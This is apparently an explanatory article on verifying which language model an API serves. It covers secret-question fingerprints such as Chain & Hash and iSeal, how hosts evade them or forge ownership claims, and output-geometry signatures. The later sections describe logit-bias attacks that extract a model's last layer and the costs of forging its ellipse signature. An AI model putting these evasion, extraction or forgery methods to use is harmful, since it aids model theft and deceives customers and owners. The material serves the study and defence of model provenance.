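|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

In the main comparison, the average area under the curve was 0.986 for TCF, 0.888 for ProFLingo and 0.793 for TRAP. TCF therefore ranks models well, but a verdict on a single suspect model can be much less certain. For Llama 3, a derived model gives on average about nine correct letters out of 20 and an unrelated one about six, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

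### Why a match does not prove ownership

Suppose a company downloads a competitor's published model, runs one of these searches on it and finds 20 prompts with strange answers. The company could then claim that it built the model and that the competitor copied it. The prompts would work on the competitor's model and its descendants and fail on unrelated models, just as a genuine owner's would. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to TRAP, ProFLingo and other fingerprints made without modifying the model.

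A low false-positive rate does not prevent false claims of ownership, because someone can pick the questions after seeing how the suspect model answers them, then say they planted the answers. A court sees only a question and an odd reply, and cannot tell from these whether anyone trained the model to give that reply.

Even an honest claimant can misread a match. Wu, Bai and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on Mistral 7B's answers to 2,472 ordinary multiple-choice questions. The area under the curve for TCF rose from 0.31 to 0.88 after this training, although the Llama model contained none of Mistral's weights. Mistral's owner might object to this use of the model's answers, but that is a different complaint from accusing someone of running a stolen copy.

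To be convincing, an owner therefore has to show that they did not pick the answers after examining the suspect, and that their claim to the model is older than the suspect's.

### Chain & Hash

Russinovich and colleagues try to meet the first of these requirements by preventing the claimant from choosing the answers. Their method, Chain & Hash, uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. The same text always produces the same number, but even a tiny change to the text produces an unrelated one. Nobody knows a faster way to find a text that produces a particular number than to try one text after another.

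The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question q_i, they join the text of that question to the full set of questions Q and the full list of answers R, and compute

H_i = Hash(q_i ‖ Q ‖ R)

j = H_i mod 256

where ‖ means joining texts together. The remainder j is one of 256 values, each of which stands for one answer on the list. If j is 17 for the first question, the owner must train the model to give answer 17 to it. To claim ownership later, the owner reveals Q, R and the hash function. Anyone can then recompute the required answers and put the questions to the suspect.

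Including every question in each hash links them into a chain. If the hash covered only one question at a time, a false claimant could reword each question until the required answer happened to be the one the model already gave. This would take about 256 attempts per question, or 2,560 for all ten. In a chain, rewording one question reassigns all ten answers, so they all have to match at once. The probability of this happening by chance is

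(1/256)¹⁰ = (2⁻⁸)¹⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻²⁵

However, Russinovich and colleagues accept a claim if at least two of the ten answers match. This low threshold helps a genuine owner whose fingerprint is damaged. For example, when GPT-4o paraphrased the model's replies, only two of the ten expected answers remained. The researchers estimate that an unrelated model gives a required answer at most once in 1,000 questions, so the probability of two or more matches is at most about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 22,000.

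This estimate assumes the claimant gets one attempt. A false claimant could choose questions that the model already answers with phrases from the list, which gives each question a 1 in 256 chance of matching. They could then change a question, recompute the hashes and repeat until enough answers matched.

| Matches required out of ten | Chance per attempt | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
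| 2 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,500 |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 billion |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ | 10²⁴ |

An ordinary computer could make 1,500 attempts in seconds. Russinovich and colleagues state that forging a fingerprint is infeasible without fine-tuning the model. This is true if all ten answers must match, but not at their threshold of two. The claimant also supplies the list of answers and could tailor it to the suspect model. An owner could rule out both problems by depositing the questions and the list of answers with a third party before the suspect model appeared, since nobody can search for matches with a model that does not exist yet.

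The hash also does not identify who made the model, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune their own chain into it. If a thief adds a fingerprint to a stolen model, the thief's copy contains both fingerprints, while the owner's earlier version contains only the owner's. Russinovich and colleagues therefore propose settling ownership disputes by testing the earliest public version. This would not help the owner of a private model if the thief published it first, so that owner would need a reliably dated private copy.

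To make the answers more durable, Russinovich and colleagues surround the questions with random tokens during training and vary the system prompt. Without the varied prompts, telling the model to talk like a pirate suppressed the fingerprint in every model they tested. When they varied the prompts, the average probability of the expected answer was above 99% for questions made of random tokens and 82.8% for natural ones. After they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on further data, an owner needed at most 25 trials to have a 99% chance of seeing two correct answers. One combination of model and system prompt required 270 trials.

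Xu, Zhao and colleagues found that a method they call HashChain, which matches the description of Chain & Hash, was much less durable. Their version gave the expected answer 90% of the time before fine-tuning and never afterwards. They used the same training settings for every method they compared, and those settings may not have suited this one. The result therefore does not refute the original, but it does suggest that an owner should test a fingerprint's durability before relying on it.

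### Keeping part of the secret outside the model

Xiong and colleagues consider a thief who runs the stolen model and can change its replies before anyone sees them. The thief may also learn a secret question during one lawsuit and share it with other hosts, who can then train their copies not to give the secret answer. Their method, iSeal, keeps part of the secret outside the model and involves a trusted registration authority and a judge.

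The authority first draws a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits, one of about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys. The key determines the weights of a small separate network, the encoder, which turns a passage of text into a scrambled input. The owner fine-tunes the language model to recover the original passage from this input. To test a suspect, the judge picks a passage that the authority has kept, encodes it and sends it to the service. If the reply is similar enough to the original passage, the judge concludes that the service runs a stolen copy. The judge uses a different passage in each dispute, so revealing one leaves the others usable.

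The judge measures similarity by counting the sequences of words that the two texts share, which allows for some editing. The model also returns the passage in an error-correcting code, which adds redundant symbols. If the code expands a message from n symbols to N, the judge can recover the message after the thief alters up to (N − n)/2 symbols. For example, a message expanded from 20 symbols to 30 can be recovered after five changes. However, deleting one symbol can shift all the later ones, which may count as more changes than the code is guaranteed to correct. The judge then has to rely on the similarity score.

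Xiong and colleagues report that iSeal succeeded in every test on 12 models against more than ten kinds of attack, including fine-tuning, paraphrasing, deleting words and training the model to forget a revealed answer. An encoder with one wrong digit in its key never triggered the fingerprint, so it is hard for an outsider to guess a working question.

Their security proof is weaker than these results. It assumes a linear encoder, y = Mx, and shows that changing one entry of x affects the whole of y, but this does not keep M secret. If x has n entries, anyone who collects n independent pairs of x and y can solve for M, although a host might wait a long time to see that many because the judge sends few questions. The encoded questions also look nothing like ordinary language, so a host might refuse to answer them, and error correction cannot recover a message from a refusal.

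The authority also cannot tell whether the person registering a model made it. If a thief registered a leaked model first, the real owner would again have to rely on dated records.

### A host who knows how the test works

Nasery, Contente and colleagues tested ten fingerprinting methods against a host who has the weights and knows the method but not the secret questions. They measured the proportion of secret questions that no longer produced a match, and used four benchmarks to check that the model remained useful. The host evaded eight methods completely, including instructional fingerprints, Chain & Hash, ProFLingo and the scheme of Nasery, Hayase and colleagues. The proportion was 94% for EditMF, which plants facts about imaginary novels, and 65% for a method that trains a text watermark into the model's answers on one subject.

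Nasery, Contente and colleagues trace these failures to four weaknesses. Many verifiers require an exact match with a memorised answer, so a host can defeat them by interfering with a small part of the reply. Models also tend to assign unusually high probability to memorised answers, which can reveal which replies to interfere with. Training the answers less firmly would lower that probability, but ordinary fine-tuning would then erase the answers more easily.

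ProFLingo and similar methods generate such unnatural-looking strings that a host can refuse them without inconveniencing ordinary customers. The watermark has a different weakness, because all the secret answers share one statistical pattern. This pattern also appeared in about 35% of the texts that the model wrote from unrelated openings, so a host could use those texts to learn it.

The headline evasion rates depend on how the verifier asks the questions and how strictly it checks the answers. When the verifier accepted the secret answer anywhere in the reply, the rate fell to 95% for Chain & Hash. It was about 90% for FPEdit, another of the eight methods, and the model lost up to a tenth of its benchmark performance. When the verifier asked each EditMF question in four different ways, the host evaded about 70% of the questions on a Llama model.

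The rates also cover individual questions, not final verdicts. Nasery, Contente and colleagues planted 128 Chain & Hash questions, so a rate of 95% leaves about six correct answers. If an unrelated model gives one such answer per 1,000 questions, it would average 0.13 correct answers across the 128, so six would be strong evidence. The looser check would raise that chance rate somewhat. Similarly, 35 of 100 watermarked replies still passed a test that about 1 in 100 ordinary replies would pass. An owner with enough questions could therefore still identify the model in these cases, but not where the host evaded every question. The experiments used chat models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and did not cover models that reason before answering or use tools.

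Nasery, Contente and colleagues make four recommendations. Secret questions should be indistinguishable from real users' questions, and the model should not be noticeably more confident about the secret answers than about others. Verification should not depend on the model repeating a memorised text exactly. The fingerprints should be independent of one another, so that a host cannot discover them by experimenting with the model.

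Later methods follow some of this advice. In DNF, Xu, Zhao and colleagues train the model to respond to a combination of style and content, such as computer code that contains a particular kind of variable name. Neither triggers the response alone, and the owner can keep writing new questions that follow the same rule. The code questions read more naturally than those of instructional fingerprinting or HashChain, and a search with generic prompts did not uncover the secret answer. After fine-tuning, the code version still worked in 34% or 98% of tests, depending on the data, and a version based on Shakespearean prose worked in 76% or 89%. But every question has the same fixed answer, so a host who learns it could block it every time. Xu, Zhao and colleagues did not test DNF against a host who alters replies.

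TCF has an advantage here because its answers are ordinary letters, so a host who blocked them would also spoil genuine multiple-choice answers. Its original prompts contain conspicuous strings, so Wu, Bai and colleagues also tried scattering the added tokens through the question, which made the prompts look more natural. They then gave an attacker half of the secret prompts to train the model to stop giving the target letters. The model stopped giving them for the leaked prompts, but with the tokens scattered over eight places, it still gave the target letter for at least 80% of the prompts that had stayed secret. The main experiments do not include a host who recognises the prompts and changes the letters in the replies.

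## Signatures in output probabilities: the subspace and the ellipse

Secret questions test the words a model writes. If an API also returns logprobs, a verifier can test those too, because the model's last steps constrain them to a particular geometric shape. Almost all current models have two of these geometric signatures. The linear signature arises because the last layer turns a short vector into a much longer one, and the ellipse signature because the model fixes the length of a vector just before that layer.

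### The subspace

A model computes its logits as ℓ = Wh. If w_1 to w_d are the columns of W, this is the same as

ℓ = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + … + h_d w_d

Every logit vector is therefore a weighted sum of the same d columns, and only the coefficients change from prompt to prompt. All possible sums form a d-dimensional subspace of the v-dimensional space, like a flat sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room. Llama 3 8B has v = 128,256 and d = 4,096, so its logits satisfy 124,160 independent linear equations. A list of numbers produced without using W would almost certainly not satisfy them all.

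For example, let W have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The logits are then (h_1, h_2, −h_1, −h_2), so the first and third must add up to zero, and so must the second and fourth. The logits (0.6, 0.8, −0.8, −0.6) cannot come from this model, because the first and third add up to −0.2.

APIs usually return logprobs, which differ from the logits by a constant that is the same for every token. The verifier can remove this constant by centring, which means subtracting the average logprob from each logprob. For example, the logits (0.6, 0.8, −0.6, −0.8) give logprobs of about −1.02, −0.82, −2.22 and −2.42. Their average is −1.62, and subtracting it gives back the original logits. If the logits do not average zero, centring gives the logits minus their average. Centring is a linear operation, so the centred outputs of a model also lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions.

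In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta tested this signature on Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They took an output from one checkpoint of the smallest model and tried to reproduce it as a mixture of outputs from each candidate checkpoint in turn. This worked only for the checkpoint that had produced the output and failed even for the checkpoints just before and after it.

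The signature depends only on W, so it does not reveal changes elsewhere in the model. If an endpoint's logits change but its subspace stays the same, the provider may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, propose the subspace as evidence of ownership and argue that two different models cannot share one. Their claim is reasonable for models trained separately, but a fine-tuned model shares its parent's subspace if the training did not change W. The shared subspace helps an owner trace descendants, although a host can evade the test by slightly fine-tuning the last layer.

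### Copying the subspace

An outsider can learn the subspace without seeing W. Any d outputs are enough, as long as none is a mixture of the others, because every further output is then a mixture of these d. In the four-token example, two outputs are enough.

An attacker who doesn't know d can keep collecting outputs until new ones stop adding new directions. Because of rounding errors, no real output is an exact mixture of earlier ones, so the attacker computes the singular values of the collected outputs. These measure how much the outputs vary in successive directions, and they drop sharply after the d-th. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this drop to estimate the hidden sizes of six open models. Five estimates were within one of the true size. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because the model's hidden states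 effectively used only 757 dimensions.

Commercial APIs returned at most a few logprobs per step, but several also let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to ban a word. An attacker can use a large bias B to push any token i into the list of top logprobs. If R is the token that was originally most likely, z denotes the original logits and y the logprobs returned with the bias, then

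z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

In the earlier example about the capital of France, "blue" has a logit of 0 and "Paris" a logit of 3. With a bias of 10 on "blue", the API returns about 0 for "blue" and −7 for "Paris". The formula gives −7 − 0 + 10 = 3, which is the correct gap between the two logits. An API that returns five logprobs reveals four gaps per query, so recovering the complete output for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries.

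Carlini and colleagues used this technique to recover the last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They estimated that recovering the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost about $2,000. They also found the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo and confirmed it with OpenAI, which asked them not to publish it. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack to them. Finlayson and colleagues independently collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo in 2024. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th, and they guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only inflate the estimate.

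The attack recovers W only up to an unknown d × d matrix G, because a model with last layer WG and hidden state G⁻¹h produces the same logits. A forger doesn't need to know G, since WG and W have the same subspace. Anyone who has collected d outputs can mix them in any proportions, and the result will pass the linear test. A provider can also take the logits of a cheaper model and move them to a nearby point in the target's subspace. The linear signature can therefore tell models apart when providers are honest, but it offers little protection against a provider trying to pass one model off as another.

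### From a sphere to an ellipse

The ellipse signature adds a constraint that is harder to copy. Before the last layer, most current models rescale a vector x with a step called root-mean-square normalisation:

norm(x) = x / √(ε + average of x_i²)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Without it, the result has length √d whatever the length of x. Dividing by √d as well simplifies this to a vector x̂ of length 1, which lies on the surface of a sphere. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number γ_i and may add another, β_i, which gives the hidden state h_i = γ_i x̂_i + β_i. Multiplying by W produces the logits. These steps can stretch, rotate and shift the sphere, but they always produce an ellipse (strictly, an ellipsoid) inside the d-dimensional subspace. Some models use layer normalisation instead, which also subtracts the average of x and so gives an ellipse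 with one dimension fewer.

In the four-token example, let every γ_i be 1 and every β_i be 0, so that h has length 1. The logits must then satisfy ℓ_1² + ℓ_2² = 1 as well as the two linear equations. This W maps the circle of hidden states to a larger circle. Doubling its first column would change the constraint to (ℓ_1/2)² + ℓ_2² = 1, which describes an ellipse.

To test an output, the verifier runs the model's last steps backwards. They find the h for which Wh, after centring, comes closest to the centred logprobs, then undo β and γ and check whether the resulting vector has length 1. In the example, the first entry of the best h is half the difference between the first and third logprobs, and the second entry is half the difference between the second and fourth.

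| Centred logprobs | Best h | Fitting error | Length of h | Linear test | Ellipse test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, −0.6, −0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.71 | Pass | Fail |
| (0.6, 0.8, −0.8, −0.6) | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.2 | 0.99 | Fail | Fail |

A forger who didn't know the ellipse might produce the vector (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) by averaging two genuine outputs, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). The last vector has a best h of almost exactly the right length, so a verifier who allowed for rounding and checked only the length might accept it. It fails because it lies outside the subspace, so the verifier also has to check the fitting error.

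Temperature complicates the test if the API divides the logits by it before computing the logprobs. In a model without β, this divides the length by the same number. Finlayson and colleagues point out in the ellipse paper, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, that a constant temperature leaves all the outputs equally far from the ellipse, so a verifier can still recognise the pattern from several outputs. One generation step is enough only if the verifier knows the temperature, because a single output of (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), for example, could be genuine if the temperature were √2.

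### Telling real models apart

Finlayson and colleagues tested whether the ellipse adds anything to the linear signature by giving each impostor the target's linear signature. They took outputs from four open models, Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-OSS, and moved each output into the subspaces of the other models. The models have different vocabularies, so the researchers chose the point in the new subspace that best preserved the probabilities of the tokens the two models share. They then measured the distance to each ellipse. The ellipse of the model that produced the output was always the closest, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

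The experiment did not include deliberate attempts to land on the ellipse. Anyone who knows W, γ and β can easily land on it by taking any point in the subspace, working backwards to x̂ and rescaling it to length 1. The ellipse therefore protects against forgery only when the model's last layer is secret. It could also help someone check a supposed leak of a private model. If outputs from the private API lie on the ellipse computed from the leaked file, the file very probably contains the real last layer.

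Like the subspace, the ellipse probably cannot reveal quantisation. Finlayson and colleagues expect the signature to remain intact because providers generally do not quantise the last layer. A customer checking for quantisation would need one of the statistical tests described earlier.

### Recovering the ellipse

An ellipse is harder to copy than a subspace because it has many more unknowns. In d dimensions, an attacker can describe it by an equation of the form

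Σ_{i≤j} Q_ij x_i x_j + Σ_i P_i x_i = 1

Q has d(d + 1)/2 unknowns and P has d, for a total of d(d + 3)/2. Each output supplies one linear equation, so the attacker needs about that many outputs. For d = 2 this is five, the number of points needed to determine an ellipse on paper. For Llama 3 8B it is 8,394,752, about two thousand times as many as finding the subspace requires.

Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a language model with a million parameters and a hidden size of 64. An earlier fitting method from Carlini and colleagues sometimes failed on small models, because ε leaves the outputs slightly inside the ellipse and the best-fitting surface may not be an ellipse. The new method considers only ellipses. Its estimates of the centre, rotation and stretching closely matched the true values, although it slightly underestimated the stretching. Collecting more outputs improved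 the fit, but with diminishing returns.

Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that rotating the hidden states and applying the opposite rotation to W leaves every logit unchanged, so even a perfect fit to any set of outputs can't reveal which rotation the real model uses. A forger doesn't need to know the rotation, because all the rotated versions have the same ellipse.

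Buying the outputs becomes expensive as models grow. The attacker needs roughly d² outputs and about d logprobs from each, while the API returns only a few logprobs per query. The number of queries therefore grows roughly as d³, and slightly faster once the attacker runs out of one-token prompts and has to send longer ones. The ellipse paper estimates the cost at OpenAI's prices in September 2025:

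| Model | Hidden size | Outputs needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | at most 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, priced like GPT-4 Turbo | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16,487,421 |

The cost estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo uses the upper limit on its hidden size. If the true size is 4,096, the cost falls to about $103,000, which a competitor or a government could afford.

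The attacker must then fit the ellipse. Solving n equations in n unknowns by standard methods takes time proportional to n³. Here n is proportional to the square of the hidden size d, so the time grows as d⁶, and doubling d multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed an ellipse-fitting algorithm on 64 processors for hidden sizes from 8 to 256. They extrapolated that fitting the ellipse of a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take an estimated thousands of years, though they caution that the figure is only meant to give an intuition.

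### How strong the protection is

The estimate of thousands of years depends heavily on the computer. For a hidden size of 4,096, solving the equations directly would take about 4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The largest supercomputers perform around 10¹⁸ operations per second, so at full speed they would need less than seven minutes. For a hidden size of 8,192, they would need about seven hours. Storing the equations would be hard but not impossible, taking roughly 560 terabytes in the first case and nine petabytes in the second.

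These figures are optimistic for the attacker because they ignore errors in the data. Even slightly inaccurate logprobs may ruin the solution. In Khilar's simulation of a model with a hidden size of 64, errors in the recovered W grew in proportion to the noise in the logits, and the hidden size remained easy to read off even with heavy noise. This is fairly encouraging for an attacker, but it is weak evidence about models with hidden sizes of several thousand. Finlayson and colleagues found that approximate fitting methods badly damaged the accuracy of the recovered ellipse. On this evidence, forging a large model's ellipse looks impractical for an ordinary research group, but it is unclear whether an attacker with a supercomputer could do it.

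The difficulty is also polynomial, so it grows as a fixed power of the hidden size d. In ordinary cryptography, each extra bit in a secret key doubles the work of guessing it and adds almost no work for honest users. To strengthen the ellipse, a provider would have to increase the hidden size, which adds computation throughout the model. Developers choose the hidden size for other reasons.

There is also no proof that a forger must recover the ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues show that if an attacker has too few outputs, many ellipses pass through all of them, so the attacker cannot generally tell whether a new point lies on the right one. But they allow the ellipse to have any centre. Many models, including the Llama family, have no β, so their ellipses are centred on zero and the negative of any genuine output also lies on the ellipse. In the four-token example, an attacker who has seen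 only (0.6, 0.8, −0.6, −0.8) can submit (−0.6, −0.8, 0.6, 0.8), which passes both tests.

This forgery has little practical use because it reverses the token ranking, making the least likely token the most likely, and a verifier could reject the output as nonsense. It does show that producing some output on the ellipse can be much easier than finding the ellipse, but not whether an attacker could easily forge a plausible output. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that the ellipse paper had shown resistance only to parameter forgery and that output forgery remained an open question. No later paper appears to have reported a faster attack, and Khilar presents his work as an explanation of the known one.

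A customer can learn a model's subspace from the official API and compare it with the subspace of a reseller's model, but recovering the ellipse of a large model would be as hard for the customer as for a forger. So in practice the provider would have to share the ellipse with a trusted auditor, as a kind of secret key.

### Who can still obtain logprobs

Both signatures need more logprobs than APIs normally return. Twenty logprobs from one step cannot show whether an output lies in a subspace with thousands of dimensions, because some mixture of the columns will almost always match any 20 numbers. They can occasionally rule a model out if they fall outside the range that its ellipse allows for those tokens, but they cannot confirm that the output came from it. The verifier therefore needs a logit bias, or the provider's cooperation, to obtain the rest.

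An attacker can recover logits without logprobs if the API accepts a logit bias. The attacker raises a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the bias required measures the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, the best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the API returned five logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues later recovered an approximate last layer from token rankings alone.

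In the ellipse paper, Finlayson and colleagues described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still offered logprobs, and only for a few models. That description may have been too narrow, since Cai and colleagues had obtained logprobs from DeepSeek in March 2025. Support in OpenAI's newer models is inconsistent. In a forum thread from about March 2026, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers obtained logprobs from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off. Requests for two or more alternatives per step often caused server errors, although GPT-5.4 later returned 20. One developer quoted an error message stating that reasoning models do not support logprobs.

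If that rule still applies, customers cannot get logprobs from OpenAI's flagship. The model page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning settings from low to max, with no way to switch reasoning off. According to OpenAI's documentation, customers can't switch it off in GPT-6.1 Sol either, though they can in the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra. Customers therefore probably cannot see logprobs for the models that a dishonest reseller has most reason to counterfeit.

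## Token rankings as a signature, and what they leak

A provider that withholds logprobs could still return the tokens ranked by probability. In their 2026 paper on token rankings, Finlayson and colleagues show that a long enough ranking can identify a model by itself. They also found that very long rankings reveal an approximate copy of the model's last layer, so a provider has to choose a length that identifies the model without exposing too much of it.

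Changing the temperature changes tokens' logprobs but not their ranking, so a verifier that compares rankings doesn't need to know the temperature. A repetition penalty can still change the ranking.

### Which rankings are possible

A ranking is feasible for an unembedding matrix W if some hidden state h produces logits Wh in that order. In the example about the capital of France, the rows of W were (1, 1) for "Paris", (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "Lyon" and (2, −4) for "blue". No hidden state can rank "the" first, because its row is a weighted average of the other three:

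(1, 0) = 0.6 × (1, 1) + 0.2 × (0, 1) + 0.2 × (2, −4)

The logit of "the" is therefore always the same weighted average of the other three logits. An average cannot be larger or smaller than all the numbers that go into it, so "the" can never rank first or last. This rules out 12 of the 24 possible rankings, and the other 12 are all feasible.

For each pair of tokens, the hidden states that give both the same logit form a line through the origin. The six pairs give six lines, which divide the plane into 12 sectors. Each sector has its own ranking, so there are exactly 12 rankings. If h starts at (2, 1) and rotates clockwise, it first crosses the line where "Lyon" and "blue" are tied, and those two tokens swap places. Each later crossing swaps another pair of tokens that are adjacent in the ranking, until h reaches (−2, −1) and the original ranking is reversed.

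*Permutations of point sets in ℝᵈ* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) uses an election to describe a similar picture. Candidates and voters are points on a map of political opinions, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. The line halfway between two candidates separates the voters who prefer one from those who prefer the other. Four candidates on a flat map allow at most 18 rankings, however many people vote. The limit would be 12 without the fixed bonus that ranking by distance in effect adds to each candidate's score. The higher limit would apply to a model that adds a fixed number to each token's logit.

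For models without such a bonus, Thomas Cover worked out the number of feasible rankings in 1967. If the rows of W have no special alignment, the number depends only on the vocabulary size v and the hidden size d, and follows the recurrence

Q(v, d) = Q(v − 1, d) + (v − 1) Q(v − 1, d − 1)

To see why, suppose a model with v − 1 tokens gains one more. The new token can tie with any of the v − 1 old ones. The hidden states that produce a particular tie form a space with one fewer dimension, in which the old tokens have Q(v − 1, d − 1) rankings. For each of these rankings, a small change in h moves the new token from just below the tied token to just above it, which adds one ranking to the total.

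With a single dimension, h can only be positive or negative, so Q(v, 1) = 2. Two tokens can also have only two rankings. The recurrence gives the rest:

| Tokens (v) | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | All possible rankings (v!) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 72 | 120 |
| 6 | 2 | 30 | 172 | 720 |
| 7 | 2 | 42 | 352 | 5,040 |

For four tokens and two dimensions, the calculation is Q(3, 2) + 3 × Q(3, 1) = 6 + 3 × 2 = 12. For seven tokens and three dimensions, it is 172 + 6 × 30 = 352, or about 7% of the possible rankings.

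At realistic sizes, only a tiny proportion of rankings is feasible. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and a hidden size of 400, Finlayson and colleagues calculate about 10^2,608 feasible rankings out of about 10^130,271. For Llama 3 8B, a generous upper limit on the number of feasible rankings is v^(2d), or about 10^41,800, while the total number of rankings, v!, is about 10^599,000. A full ranking from an unrelated model would therefore have practically no chance of being feasible for Llama.

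Researchers had known about the narrow last layer for years, but mainly saw it as a possible weakness. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved that if d is too small, in some contexts the model cannot reproduce the true probabilities of the next word. The ranking signature uses the same limitation to identify a model.

### How to test a ranking

The verifier needs the weights of the last layer and a ranking from the endpoint. Each pair of neighbours in the ranking gives one inequality that h must satisfy. If token a is directly above token b, then

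(w_a − w_b) · h > 0

where w_a and w_b are the rows of W for the two tokens. A ranking of v tokens gives v − 1 such inequalities in d unknowns. Linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, can find an h that satisfies them all or establish that none exists.

For a top-k ranking, the verifier requires the first k tokens to be in the given order and to rank above all the others, whose order doesn't matter. If a top-k ranking is infeasible, adding more tokens cannot make it feasible. The smallest k at which a ranking becomes infeasible is its feasibility boundary, and a higher boundary means the ranking is closer to one that W could produce.

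Consider the ranking "Paris, Lyon, blue, the" in the four-token example. The hidden state (1, 2) gives "Paris" a logit of 3, "Lyon" 2, "the" 1 and "blue" −6, so the top-2 ranking "Paris, Lyon" is feasible. The top-3 ranking "Paris, Lyon, blue" would require:

- h_1 > 0, to put "Paris" above "Lyon"
- h_2 > 0.4 h_1, to put "Lyon" above "blue"
- h_2 < 0.25 h_1, to put "blue" above "the"

No h satisfies all three, so the boundary is 3. A real vocabulary is too large to try every k in turn, so the verifier can use binary search, which tests the middle of the remaining range and discards half of it each time. For 100,000 tokens this takes about 17 tests.

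### Why very short rankings identify nothing

In the four-token example, the verifier could rule out W from the first token alone if that token were "the". This rarely works with real models. A token can never come first if its row lies inside the shape formed by the other rows, as the row for "the" does. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, almost every row lies on the outside, even if there are many more tokens than dimensions. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) reports that tokens that can never come first are possible but rare.

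A narrow last layer doesn't have to restrict which token ranks first. According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), two dimensions are enough for a model to identify the most likely token and give its probability as accurately as desired. For example, if the rows of W are evenly spaced around a circle, pointing h at any row makes that row's token the most likely. Longer lists of top tokens are also fairly unrestricted. Basri and Jacobs prove in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (2026) that even a random last layer can produce accurate probabilities for a rather large number of top tokens.

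As k increases, rankings go quite suddenly from mostly feasible to mostly infeasible. When Finlayson and colleagues tested random rankings on random matrices with 10,000 rows and 100 columns, the change came between k = 9 and k = 16. Trained models share more of their rankings than random matrices do, because they learn similar facts about language. The change should therefore come at a larger k for two trained models, but only experiments can show how much larger.

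Collecting more rankings doesn't help if each one is too short. The verifier tests every generation step separately and can choose a new h for each, so if a rival model can produce all the top-k rankings of a given length, a thousand of them are no more informative than one. The statistical tests described earlier, by contrast, gain power with every additional reply.

### Tests on Pythia and Olmo

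Finlayson and colleagues took 100 full rankings from Pythia 70M, which has a vocabulary of 50,304 and a hidden size of 512. They used the second-to-last checkpoint of the version trained on text with repeated documents removed, then tested whether other last layers could have produced the same rankings.

| Last layer tested | Feasibility boundary |
|---|---|
| The same checkpoint | None, apart from occasional solver errors |
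| The same checkpoint after one more training step | Above 512, but no full ranking was feasible |
| The final checkpoint of the same model | Below 512 |
| Pythia 70M trained on text with duplicates | Half the rankings infeasible by about 370 |
| An untrained model with random weights | Below 100 |

The extra training step changed no weight by more than 0.000122, yet it made all 100 full rankings infeasible. Storing the weights with fewer digits also changed the signature completely. The signature is therefore useful to a customer checking for exactly the advertised weights, although it covers only the last layer. An owner looking for fine-tuned descendants can use it only if the fine-tuning left that layer unchanged.

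A full ranking is easily upset because many tokens have nearly equal logits. If the logits of 50,304 tokens spanned a range of 20, the average gap between neighbours would be 0.0004. A change in W that shifted some logits by more than this would reverse many neighbouring pairs. The verifier can try to restore the order by choosing a different h, but h has only 512 adjustable numbers with which to put 50,303 pairs in order.

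This also explains why the boundaries lie around the hidden size. With 512 adjustable numbers, h can put almost any 512 tokens in any order relative to each other. Below that length, a ranking can fail only because some token outside the top k must rank above one inside it. Finlayson and colleagues found that without this second requirement, the boundaries for all the models except the one-step copy would lie just above d, and the test would barely distinguish a close relative from a random matrix. The larger Pythia 160M had higher boundaries only because its hidden size is 768, so boundaries are hard to compare between models of different widths.

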